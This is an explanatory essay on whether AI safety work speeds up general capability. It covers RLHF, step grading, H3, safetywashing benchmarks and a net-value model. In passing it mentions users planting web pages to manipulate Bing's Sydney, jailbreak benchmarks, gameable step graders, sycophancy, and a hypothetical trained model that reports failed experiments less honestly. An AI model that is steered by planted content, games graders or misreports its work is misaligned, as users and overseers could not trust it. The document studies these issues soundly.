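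These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and the two men disagreed more about how much of its impact was due to RLHF. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half, which would be at least four to eight weeks. If Christiano was right that supervised training would have done nearly as well, RLHF's contribution was close to zero.

A few weeks later, Habryka thought he had found a natural experiment in Microsoft's newly released Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney. Another commenter guessed that it had been through supervised training but not RLHF, and it behaved so badly that Habryka judged it commercially unviable. Others doubted this, and one pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not, which suggested that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. Sydney also searched the web, where users planted pages to manipulate it.

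A cleaner comparison was between OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, of which only the second had been trained with RLHF against a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, while another commenter thought the newer generation was clearly better at dialogue. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying data, so even this pair doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The two impressions could both be right if, as someone in the thread suggested, RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent terrible ones. Average scores would then understate RLHF's commercial value, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares most about the terrible answers.

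Christiano conceded during the exchange that most of the follow-up research he had hoped RLHF would enable did not work well on models like GPT-3. He had underestimated the scale it would need by a factor of about 100. This concession bears more directly on differential progress, because it means safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime.

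### Grading each step

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post written after OpenAI's o3 model appeared, accepts RLHF as long as it is used to make models helpful and doesn't greatly increase their capability. It objects to reinforcement learning that makes models more capable by rewarding results, because such training rewards planning and because people can no longer trust a model's written reasoning once the model has learned to write whatever leads to a rewarded answer.

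In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) compared outcome supervision, which grades the final answer, with process supervision, which grades every step. They argued that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse and because people can more easily check what it rewards. Earlier research had found that models trained on outcomes often reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning.

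One example problem in "Let's Verify Step by Step" leads to the equation *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5. A correct solution rewrites this as 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 and gets *x* = 14. Suppose a model fails to double the 7, writes 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 and answers 7. An outcome label records only that the solution is wrong, while step labels show where the error occurred. If a second error happened to bring the answer back to 14, the outcome label would mark the whole solution correct.

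Contractors labelled the steps of model-written solutions up to the first mistake, producing PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions with wrong answers that their current grader had scored highly, and estimated from a smaller simulation that this selection made labels 2.6 times as useful. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. For example, five steps at 98% each give a score of 0.90, which drops to 0.09 if one step falls to 10%.

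In the main test, a model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem and the grader picked one. The process reward model's picks were right on 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The comparison is uneven because the two graders had learned from different solutions. But step grading also did better in smaller experiments where both graders learned from the same solutions and a large grader stood in for the human labellers. A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had found no difference in final accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attributed the different result to the smaller amount of step-level data in that study.

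"Let's Verify Step by Step" concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, and expressed hope that this would lead more developers to adopt it. Its argument for a gain in safety is plausible, but its tests measured only capability, by counting how often the grader picked a solution with a correct final answer. The model that wrote the solutions was never trained against the grader, so the study can't show whether process supervision makes a model's reasoning more honest or easier to follow.

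### Step grading without the people

OpenAI released PRM800K to encourage research on alignment. Much of the work that followed aimed to avoid paying people to label steps. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), Math-Shepherd estimates how good a step is by having a model continue from it several times and counting how often the continuations reach the right answer. OmegaPRM produces such labels at larger scale by searching over possible continuations. The title of the paper that introduced it states a capability goal: *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), another AI model labels the steps after seeing the correct final answer.

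These methods keep the precise feedback but lose much of the safety argument. If a step counts as good because it tends to lead to the right answer, the grader is again rewarding results, now step by step, rather than reasoning that a person has read and approved. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a learned step grader can be gamed like other reward models, a problem developers had avoided for final answers by checking them with programs. It also describes an extension to agents, where it is often unclear whether a single action was right and developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

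Step graders have limits as capability tools too. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing step graders typically failed on problems harder than the standard sets, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *LeanPRM* trains a grader for proofs in ordinary language, using step labels from Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its labels keep more of the original purpose than labels based on counting successful continuations, because a formal check at least tests whether the step is valid.

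### Interpretability and the H3 architecture

In the third case, safety researchers built no training infrastructure. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. They argued that Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, learn from examples in a prompt mostly through this ability.

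*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) aimed to improve the state space model, a rival to the Transformer. A Transformer's attention mechanism compares every word with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. The computation for a state space model grows only slightly faster than the length, but these models were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two artificial tasks based on the abilities that Olsson and colleagues had described. In the induction head task, a model has to recall which symbol followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. In associative recall, it sees pairs of letters and numbers and has to produce the number that goes with a given letter.

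Attention scored 100% on both tasks. On the induction head task, two existing state space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%, compared with 5% for guessing. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs couldn't remember particular items or compare items across a text, and built a layer called H3 to do both. One part of H3 keeps a record of recent symbols, and another stores a selected symbol for the rest of the sequence. The layer compares items by multiplying the outputs of these parts with the current input. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks.

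The improvement carried over to real text, as measured by perplexity. This is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The older designs scored 24.9 and 24.0, H3 scored 21.0 and a Transformer scored 20.6. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers scored 19.6, and larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times faster than Transformers. But most of the hybrid's lead over the Transformer doesn't depend on H3, because one of the older designs reached 19.8 with the same two attention layers. The contribution from interpretability is clearer without attention, where H3 closed most of the gap between the older designs and the Transformer.

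*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* calls H3 a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* claims that interpretability has had a much wider influence, with studies of attention leading to numerous fundamental improvements in models. But it counts informal, ad hoc analysis as interpretability, a definition that would also cover much ordinary engineering.

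### Whether to publish

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan's 2023 post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, distinguishes several ways such work could advance capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to understand could also make it more capable, though they knew of no case where this had happened. Interpretability tools could help developers improve models faster. A finding could also inspire new designs, as the work on induction heads had for two recent papers, according to those papers' authors.

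They don't find this short list very reassuring. Interpretability may have contributed little to capabilities because it was not yet good enough to contribute much to anything, in which case both benefits and harms will grow as it improves. They also expect a few findings to have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. They recommend that researchers first show a few trusted people any work that could greatly advance capabilities, and publish the rest widely. Secrecy also has drawbacks, since it excludes newcomers and reduces criticism.

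The researchers they consulted disagreed. Stephen Casper pointed out that techniques for making networks interpretable usually make them perform worse. Another respondent thought that reliably detecting deception would require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, and that this knowledge would probably bring massive capability gains. Neel Nanda thought that choosing what to research matters more than choosing whether to publish. He would ask whether a result directly helps capability researchers, but thought it hopeless to work out what others might build on a fundamental insight.

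H3 doesn't fit neatly into any one of Nanda's categories. Olsson and colleagues published an explanation of Transformers, and to foresee H3 they would have had to realise that someone could turn that explanation into a test for other architectures to pass. The same may happen with environments for interpretability research, since a model trained in one could produce many such explanations.

### The missing comparison

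Most of the disagreement is about how AI would have developed if nobody had done the research. The experiments above can't show this, because they compare models and so only measure what a method does to a model. The nearest thing to evidence is what other groups were doing at the time.

Uesato and colleagues had already published on step grading in 2022, which suggests that OpenAI's study changed the timing only a little. But one of them was Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early RLHF work on language models before moving to DeepMind. When one small community produces several versions of an idea, they are weak evidence that outsiders would soon have had it. Habryka made the same complaint about RLHF, since the only other laboratory he knew of with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which had much the same people. Christiano said that John Schulman, whose team he believed built ChatGPT,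 would have developed RLHF or something as good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman was motivated by safety too.

The evidence from outside that community is somewhat better. Bai and colleagues describe LaMDA, a Google chatbot that learned from human ratings by supervised methods, without reinforcement learning. Google was therefore working on the same problem and had a partial substitute. For H3, Fu and colleagues credit the associative recall task to work other than the induction head study, and existing state space models did worse than attention on that task too. Fu and colleagues might therefore have found the weakness without Anthropic's research, though perhaps later.

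If others would soon have done the work anyway, the project did less good as well as less harm. A defender of RLHF can't say that it would have arrived within months anyway and also credit the project with everything safety researchers later did with it. The defender has to count both benefits and harms over the same few months, and Christiano's concession about follow-up research suggests that the benefit during that time was smaller than he had hoped.

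The cases are also a biased sample. People still argue about RLHF because it became so important, whereas safety projects that had no effect on capabilities rarely get a retrospective. A developer therefore can't use three famous examples to estimate how likely a new environment is to advance general capabilities. The examples do show that a safety motive does little to prevent this. PRM800K was released with the stated hope of encouraging alignment research, and within about a year other researchers had automated the labelling to improve mathematical reasoning.

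## Measuring whether safety improved more than general capability

A developer who claims differential progress has to measure changes in general capability as well as in safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the comparison with three imaginary models. Model A is the starting point. Model B does better than A on a safety metric and equally well on general capability, so it is plainly safer. Model C does better than A on both, so its overall effect on safety is less clear.

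In their anomaly-detection example, they plot each image classifier's detection score against its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. A point above the trend for ordinary classifiers indicates differential progress.

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the aim as improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but they add "so to speak". They are right to qualify the phrase, because dividing a raw safety score by a raw capabilities score gives a nearly meaningless number.

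### Putting the two gains on one scale

Suppose an environment raises a model's honesty score from 50 to 60 and its general benchmark score from 70 to 72. The ratio of the gains is 5 to 1. If someone reports honesty on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, the ratio becomes 1 to 20, though the model hasn't changed.

One remedy is to standardise each gain by dividing it by the standard deviation of that score across a group of comparable models. If the standard deviation is 20 for honesty and 4 for the general benchmark, a 10-point gain in honesty and a 2-point gain on the benchmark are each half a standard deviation, so the environment improved both equally. But the result depends on the group. Adding some very weak models might raise the benchmark's standard deviation to 16, which would reduce the 2-point gain to an eighth of a standard deviation. A developer could make spillover look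 small this way, so the group has to be fixed in advance.

The ratio of safety gain to capability gain is also unreliable when the capability gain is close to zero. A rise of a tenth of a point in general capability makes the ratio very large, and an equally small fall makes it negative, although both changes may be noise. It is better to report the two gains separately, or to subtract from the safety gain whatever improvement the capability gain would have brought by default.

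Even a standardised score doesn't measure harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of 210 benchmarks, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has tied the scale to real outcomes. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content, so its failure rate was about twice as high for hateful content. But people ask for hateful content more often, so the expected number of failures was about six times as high, at 69 per million queries compared with 11.

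### A capability score for every model

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely existing safety benchmarks track general capability. They use the term to mean presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. This is easy when scores on a safety benchmark rise with capability, because a developer can train a larger model and report its better score as progress on safety.

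Their method has four steps:

1. They collect many models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The result is the benchmark matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They standardise each column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
3. They find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the columns that varies most from model to model. A model's capability score is *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂, where each *z* is one of its standardised scores and the squares of the weights *w* add up to 1.
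4. They rank the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and compute Spearman's correlation between the rankings. This is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

If all twelve weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The chat models' actual scores ranged from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

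Without ties, Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. Four of the differences are 1 and the other is 0, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Ren and colleagues would write this as 80%.

They ran the analysis separately on 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models, which had only learned to predict text. The capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in benchmark results among chat models and 78.3% among base models. The score therefore captures most of the differences between models, but a model could still gain a narrow skill without its score changing much.

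For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had a correlation of 67.5% on average among chat models. A safety benchmark with a similar correlation to general capability is about as distinct from it as one capability benchmark is from another. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

Ren and colleagues reversed scores where necessary so that higher always means safer. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

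| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Reasoning about sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that a language model grades highly | 78.7% |
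| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Withstanding prompts designed to defeat refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Developers often use MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as measures of alignment. But people prefer more capable assistants, so higher scores alone don't show that RLHF, or any other training on people's preferences, made a model safer. Similarly, researchers have used QuALITY, a reading test, to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, but a method that improves QuALITY scores may only be making the model better at reading.

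Knowledge of ethics rose with capability, while sycophancy and behaviour in text adventures got worse. This fits the distinction between skills and traits, but Ren and colleagues warn against predicting correlations from such distinctions. On the bias test BBQ, for example, the correlation with capability was 76.8% for questions where the text settles the answer and −37.3% for ambiguous ones. AdvGLUE, whose name suggests a test of robustness, adds typos, paraphrases and other attacks to a set of language tasks. Its correlation with capability was 65.5%, close to the 61.7% for the same tasks without the attacks.

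How strongly calibration correlated with general capability depended on how calibration was measured. Ren and colleagues compared two calibration measures with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, had a correlation of 95.5%. The root-mean-square calibration error, which compares only the model's confidence with how often it is right, had a correlation of 20.1%.

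The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. If a model always states confidence *c* and is right with frequency *p*, its score is (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), and lower is better. The first term is the calibration error, and the second mostly reflects how much the model knows. A miscalibrated model that is right 90% of the time but says 80% scores 0.10, which is better than the 0.24 scored by a perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and says 60%. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but a training environment usually changes what the model gets right, so its effect on calibration should be measured by calibration error instead.

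Ren and colleagues conclude that about half the benchmarks they studied are closely tied to capability, and that tests negatively correlated with capability, such as WMDP, are generally not prone to safetywashing. That holds when a developer trains a larger model, but a developer could also improve a WMDP score by making the model worse at everything and then report the result as a safety gain. Negative correlations also change what counts as progress. If sycophancy normally grows with capability, a training environment that makes a model more capable without making it more sycophantic improves on the default.

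### What a correlation across models can't show

A capabilities correlation compares different models that have already been trained, so it doesn't show how training in a particular environment would change one model. For example, the −66.8% correlation for sycophancy doesn't mean that every environment that teaches a useful skill also teaches flattery, since a grader could penalise flattery.

As a rough illustration from the same study, chat models had a calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models, although calibration had little correlation with accuracy in either group. The correlation would not have helped anyone predict the effect of chat training. Training can also change the correlation itself. For ambiguous BBQ questions, it was 30.8% among base models and −37.3% among chat models.

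Developers' choices seem to affect safety a good deal. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 41 models from 12 organisations. Within organisations, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and +0.26 for withstanding jailbreaks. Models from different organisations had different safety scores even when their capability scores were similar. The comparison isn't causal and included only a few models from each organisation, but the results don't suggest that capability determines a model's safety.

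A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a capabilities correlation near zero. MACHIAVELLI scores hardly changed from one model to another, and most models scored close to 100% on MoralChoice. A training environment could therefore do a lot of good or harm without changing either score much.

A safety property can matter even if it is closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to spend their effort elsewhere, because future models will probably have more of the property anyway. This advice is sensible if the default improvement is large enough and comes before people need it, but a rank correlation doesn't show either. The correlation could be 100% even if the best model scored 52 and the worst 50, which is why Ren and colleagues also look at how steeply a score rises. For a skill such as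 patching software, a high correlation is almost inevitable, so it is more useful to ask whether an environment improves patching by more than its effect on general capability would.

### Newer models and more benchmarks

Ren and colleagues' models date from 2024 or earlier, and nearly all have public weights. A larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), broadly supports their main finding. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluding eight benchmarks that separated models poorly or gave unreliable rankings. Rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability benchmarks than with rankings on other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and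 for later ones.

Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result reported in recent commercial model releases, had more in common with reasoning benchmarks than with other measures of bias. In a typical question, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A model might choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

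Benchmarks with the same scoring format also tended to rank models alike. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did, especially when another language model did the scoring. If a developer uses a language model as grader in both training and testing, some of the apparent improvement in safety may be skill at writing answers that such graders score highly.

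Another problem is that "safety" covers several quantities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models. A single underlying factor explained 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. But both had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with a test of over-refusal, which penalises a model for refusing harmless requests that sound harmful. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off. An environment that improves refusal may have taught the model to refuse more requests of every kind, and a developer has to run both kinds of test to find out.

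A correlation across only a few models can also mislead. Wang and colleagues at first found a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues used more models, but eight of their 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5, so they had fewer independent cases than the total suggests.

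Wang and colleagues also checked whether safety scores contain information beyond general capability. They removed the part of each ranking that scores on two knowledge tests could predict, then correlated what was left. AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, still correlated at 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence that AgentHarm measures something besides knowledge, but not that it measures safety in general.

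Yu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the benchmarks cover too little. Of the 210 they reviewed, 81% test only for known risks with prepared triggers, and 68% rely on a single exchange with the model. An environment that trains an agent over hours of work might have side effects that none of these tests would catch, regardless of how strongly their scores correlate with general capability.

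### Training copies of the same model

A developer can measure the effect of a protective environment by comparing three copies of a model. The developer trains one copy on that environment, trains another on ordinary tasks with the same amount of computing power, and leaves the third unchanged, then runs the same tests on all three. Because the copies started out identical, any difference in their results comes from the training or from chance.

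The ordinary tasks must be neither trivial nor impossible for the model, or almost any environment will look effective by comparison. Matching by computing power is fairer than matching by number of tasks, since attempts may be much longer in one environment than in another.

The tests should cover the target skill, safety tasks held out from training, and general benchmarks. People other than the environment's builders should write the held-out tasks and use a different grader. The general benchmarks should cover many subjects. If they were mostly programming tests and the ordinary training tasks were programming too, the copy trained on those tasks would gain a lot, and the spillover from the protective environment would look small by comparison.

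The start-up in the earlier example trains models to find hidden behaviours it has planted in small language models. It promised that a model trained this way would find 70% of them and score at most one point higher on general benchmarks than it would after ordinary programming training. All the numbers below are invented.

| Test (score out of 100) | No extra training | Ordinary programming tasks | Interpretability environment |
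|---|---|---|---|
| Finding new behaviours planted by the start-up | 40 | 46 | 72 |
| Held out: finding behaviours another team planted in other ways | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| Held out: reporting failed experiments as failures | 80 | 79 | 74 |
| General benchmarks | 60 | 64 | 63 |

The start-up's copy leads the ordinary one by 26 points on behaviours the start-up planted, but by only 5 on those the other team planted, so most of what it learned was probably specific to the start-up's way of planting them. Its general capability ended up one point lower than after ordinary training, as promised, but three points higher than with no extra training. Which comparison matters depends partly on what the buyer would have done otherwise, and therefore on how the environment affects the timing of AI progress.

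The developer can also estimate how much safety improved beyond the default. Let Δ*s* be the change in a safety score and Δ*g* the change in general capability, both measured from the untrained copy, and let *β* be the change in the safety score that normally comes with each point of general capability. The differential gain is

Δ*s* − *β*Δ*g*.

Ordinary training raised the score on the other team's behaviours by 5 points and general capability by 4, so *β* is 1.25. The interpretability environment raised general capability by 3, which would normally raise the behaviour score by 3.75. The score rose by 10, so the environment added 6.25 points beyond the default. Because *β* converts general points into safety points, the result doesn't depend on how the general benchmarks are scaled. But *β* comes from a single comparison, and other ordinary tasks would give a somewhat different value.

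The same calculation for honest reporting gives a loss. Ordinary training lowered that score by a quarter of a point for each point of general capability, so by default the score for the start-up's copy would have fallen by 0.75 points. It fell by 6, which is 5.25 points worse. The environment made differential progress on a safety-relevant skill but worsened a safety property. Averaging the two gives a gain of half a point, which hides both effects.

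Chance can produce differences of this size, so each kind of training needs several runs. Suppose each figure is the average of three runs, with general scores of 63, 64 and 65 after ordinary training and 62, 63 and 64 after the interpretability environment. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.3 to +1.3 points, so a gain above the promised limit of one point can't be ruled out. Six runs of each kind, with the same averages and spread, would narrow the interval to between −2.3 and +0.3, which is below that limit. Repeated runs are expensive for a large model, and results from a cheaper test on a small one may not carry over, as Bai and colleagues' results on RLHF suggest. Developers also tend to combine many environments in one training run, in which case it is more realistic to compare training on the full mixture with and without the new environment.

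### How the results could mislead

If the start-up's grader counts the planted behaviours that appear in the model's report but doesn't penalise false alarms, the model can learn to list every behaviour it can think of. R-Judge, an existing benchmark, has a similar weakness. Models must judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, but the headline metric gives little credit for recognising safe ones. Wang and colleagues calculated that answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, would score the same strategy at 0.5, no better than guessing.

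To check for this, the start-up could include some models with nothing planted in them and deduct points for false alarms. Suppose the copy trained in its environment then drops from 72 to 49, and the ordinary copy from 46 to 45. The lead shrinks from 26 points to 4, and the trained copy no longer reaches the promised 70%. If the other team had used the same faulty grader, its held-out test would have seemed to confirm that the skill transferred.

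Leaked test items can mislead in a different way. Suppose the other team's test has 100 items, and 10 of them also appeared in the start-up's training data. The start-up's copy solves 9 of those 10 and 36 of the other 90, or 45 in total. The ordinary copy solves 4 of the 10 and also 36 of the other 90, or 40 in total. The whole lead comes from the leaked items, and on the other 90 the environment did no better than ordinary training.

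A leak into the ordinary tasks would also make the environment look better, by making its spillover look smaller. If some general benchmark questions were among the programming tasks, removing them might lower the ordinary copy's general score from 64 to 61. The start-up's copy, still at 63, would then be two points ahead and over its limit. A developer worried about inflated safety scores may miss this leak by checking only the protective environment's training data.

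## Estimating the net effect: what would have happened anyway, and what arrives sooner

An experiment on copies of a model shows what an environment does to that model. Whether building the environment reduces risk also depends on how much sooner people get the protection, how much sooner they face the danger, and what other developers would have done anyway. Nobody can observe the world without the project, so these are all estimates, and most are rough.

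### A simple model

Suppose a project brings a protective capability forward by *a* months and the corresponding danger by *b* months. The protection then gains *a* − *b* months on the danger. Let each month of that added lead be worth *v*. An earlier danger also leaves everyone less time for other preparations, such as passing laws, securing computers and doing unrelated safety research. Let each lost month of preparation cost *c*. The net value is

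*v*(*a* − *b*) − *cb*.

The project breaks even when *va* = (*v* + *c*)*b*, or

*b*/*a* = *v*/(*v* + *c*).

This model is only illustrative, and nobody has measured *v* or *c*. But in it, whether a project is worthwhile depends heavily on the ratio between them. If lost preparation does no harm, a project is worthwhile whenever it speeds up the protection more than the danger. If *c* equals *v*, a project is worthwhile only if it speeds up the danger less than half as much as the protection, and if *c* is four times *v*, less than a fifth as much.

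For example, suppose the danger is AI systems that can hide harmful behaviour from their testers, and the protection is a reliable way to detect it. If *v* is 1 and *c* is 2, the break-even ratio is one third and the net value simplifies to *a* − 3*b*.

A narrow project builds tasks in tracing signals inside language models. It brings detection forward by four months and the danger by half a month, for a net value of 2.5. A broad project builds long programming tasks, on the grounds that safety researchers write a lot of code. It brings detection forward by two months and the danger by one and a half, for a net value of −2.5. The broad project's developer could truthfully say that it speeds up protection more than danger, but the project still does net harm because other people needed the month and a half that was lost.

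Both *a* and *b* should be averages over all possible outcomes, including unlikely ones. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody uses the narrow project's results, so *a* averages 2. Suppose also that *b* is usually 0.2, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the tasks yield knowledge every laboratory wants, which would make it 5. The average *b* is then 0.68, and the net value is −0.04. The project is slightly worse than nothing, even though it would very probably hasten the danger by less than a week.

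The model gives every month of lead the same value, but a month that puts the protection in place before the danger arrives is probably worth more than one that shortens a long period of exposure.

### Spillover into timelines

For an AI application far from AI research, such as automated negotiation, *b* is very small and could even be negative. Some people worry that speeding up any AI application will bring transformative AI closer, but Forethought sees only two ways that speeding up this kind could affect the timing. It may add to the general hype and attract investment, or it may draw talented people away from other AI work, which would slow AI down.

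Spillover is more likely with tools that automate research. For these tools, Forethought would compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued the tool and AI came later. In the model, this means comparing roughly *va* with (*v* + *c*)*b*.

Forethought adds that, however bad someone thinks shorter timelines are, the benefits will probably outweigh the harm in some circumstances. This is also true in the model, because *v*/(*v* + *c*) is always above zero, though it may be close to zero. If *c* is 99 times *v*, a project that brings protection forward by 100 days passes the test only if it brings the danger forward by no more than one day. Forethought expects forgoing useful applications to do more harm as AI drives more of what matters in the world. That would raise *v* over time, so a project that fails the test now might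 pass it later.

### What others would have done

It is easy to overestimate *a*. The relevant number is how much sooner people have the protection when they need it, not how long the environment took to build or how far ahead of everyone else it was when it came out.

Forethought lists several reasons why the net effect may be smaller than a developer hopes. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. They may also respond to a charity's investment by cutting their own, leaving the application where it would have been anyway unless the charity keeps paying. Later AI systems may be able to do the same work with very little effort. A change in technology can also make the work irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

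These effects may be slow, however, and if the market takes a year or two to adjust, the project makes a difference in the meantime. Suppose an environment puts a protective skill six months ahead, and half of the remaining lead disappears each year. Then *a* is 6 if the danger arrives immediately and 1.5 if it arrives in two years. Forethought therefore favours accelerations that bring benefits soon or at a crucial time, or that compound.

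Besides unprofitable applications, it suggests work that AI will be slow to automate because it needs human input or biological experiments. It also suggests demonstrating an application's value so that the market takes over. For training infrastructure, a demonstration that persuaded companies to buy interpretability tasks would increase *a*, but one that persuaded them to buy more environments of every kind would increase *b*.

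Substitution, where a project replaces work that others would have done, reduces *b* as well as *a*. The table shows how this changes the results for the two projects above.

| Case | *a* | *b* | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow project, with no substitution | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Narrow project, if half of each effect would have happened anyway | 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Narrow project, if others would soon have taught the protective skill | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
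| Narrow project, if others would soon have produced the general gain | 4 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Broad project, with no substitution | 2 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Broad project, if half of each effect would have happened anyway | 1 | 0.75 | −1.25 |

If substitution shrinks *a* and *b* in the same proportion, it makes a project's net effect smaller but doesn't change whether that effect is good or bad. A harmful project that somebody else would have built anyway is therefore less harmful, but not beneficial.

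Substitution shrinks *b* more than *a* when the protective skill is unprofitable and the spillover is ordinary. Laboratories already train models to finish long tasks and check their work, so models would soon have learned those habits in other environments, but perhaps nobody else was going to teach them to trace signals. Substitution shrinks *a* more when customers want the protective skill anyway and the project introduces something new that developers can copy for every other kind of work, such as a better way of grading long, vague tasks.

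The broad project can hardly have one effect without the other. The same programming skill that helps safety researchers also brings the danger sooner, so if others would have supplied that skill anyway, the project has neither effect.

### The market for environments

How many training environments would have been built anyway depends on how much companies already buy. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies founded to sell them, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor also sell environments.

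Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often the first customer of new ones. They think Anthropic wants many suppliers so that competition will lower prices. They believe OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, and that individual research teams lead the buying at Google DeepMind. They also think Surge sells to the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai. Barber and Denain report that laboratories are building more environments in-house, partly to avoid suppliers' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret.

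The two articles give these prices, from around the start of 2026:

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| A good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

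A small supplier contributes very little to AI progress on average. Suppose a start-up sells $2 million worth of tasks a year to a laboratory that spends $1 billion on environments. If environments account for half of the laboratory's progress and the start-up's tasks are of average usefulness, they contribute 0.1% of a year's progress, or about nine hours. With the values of *v* and *c* used above, the project would break even if it brought protection forward by a little over a day. This calculation doesn't apply to a start-up that invents a kind of environment that others copy.

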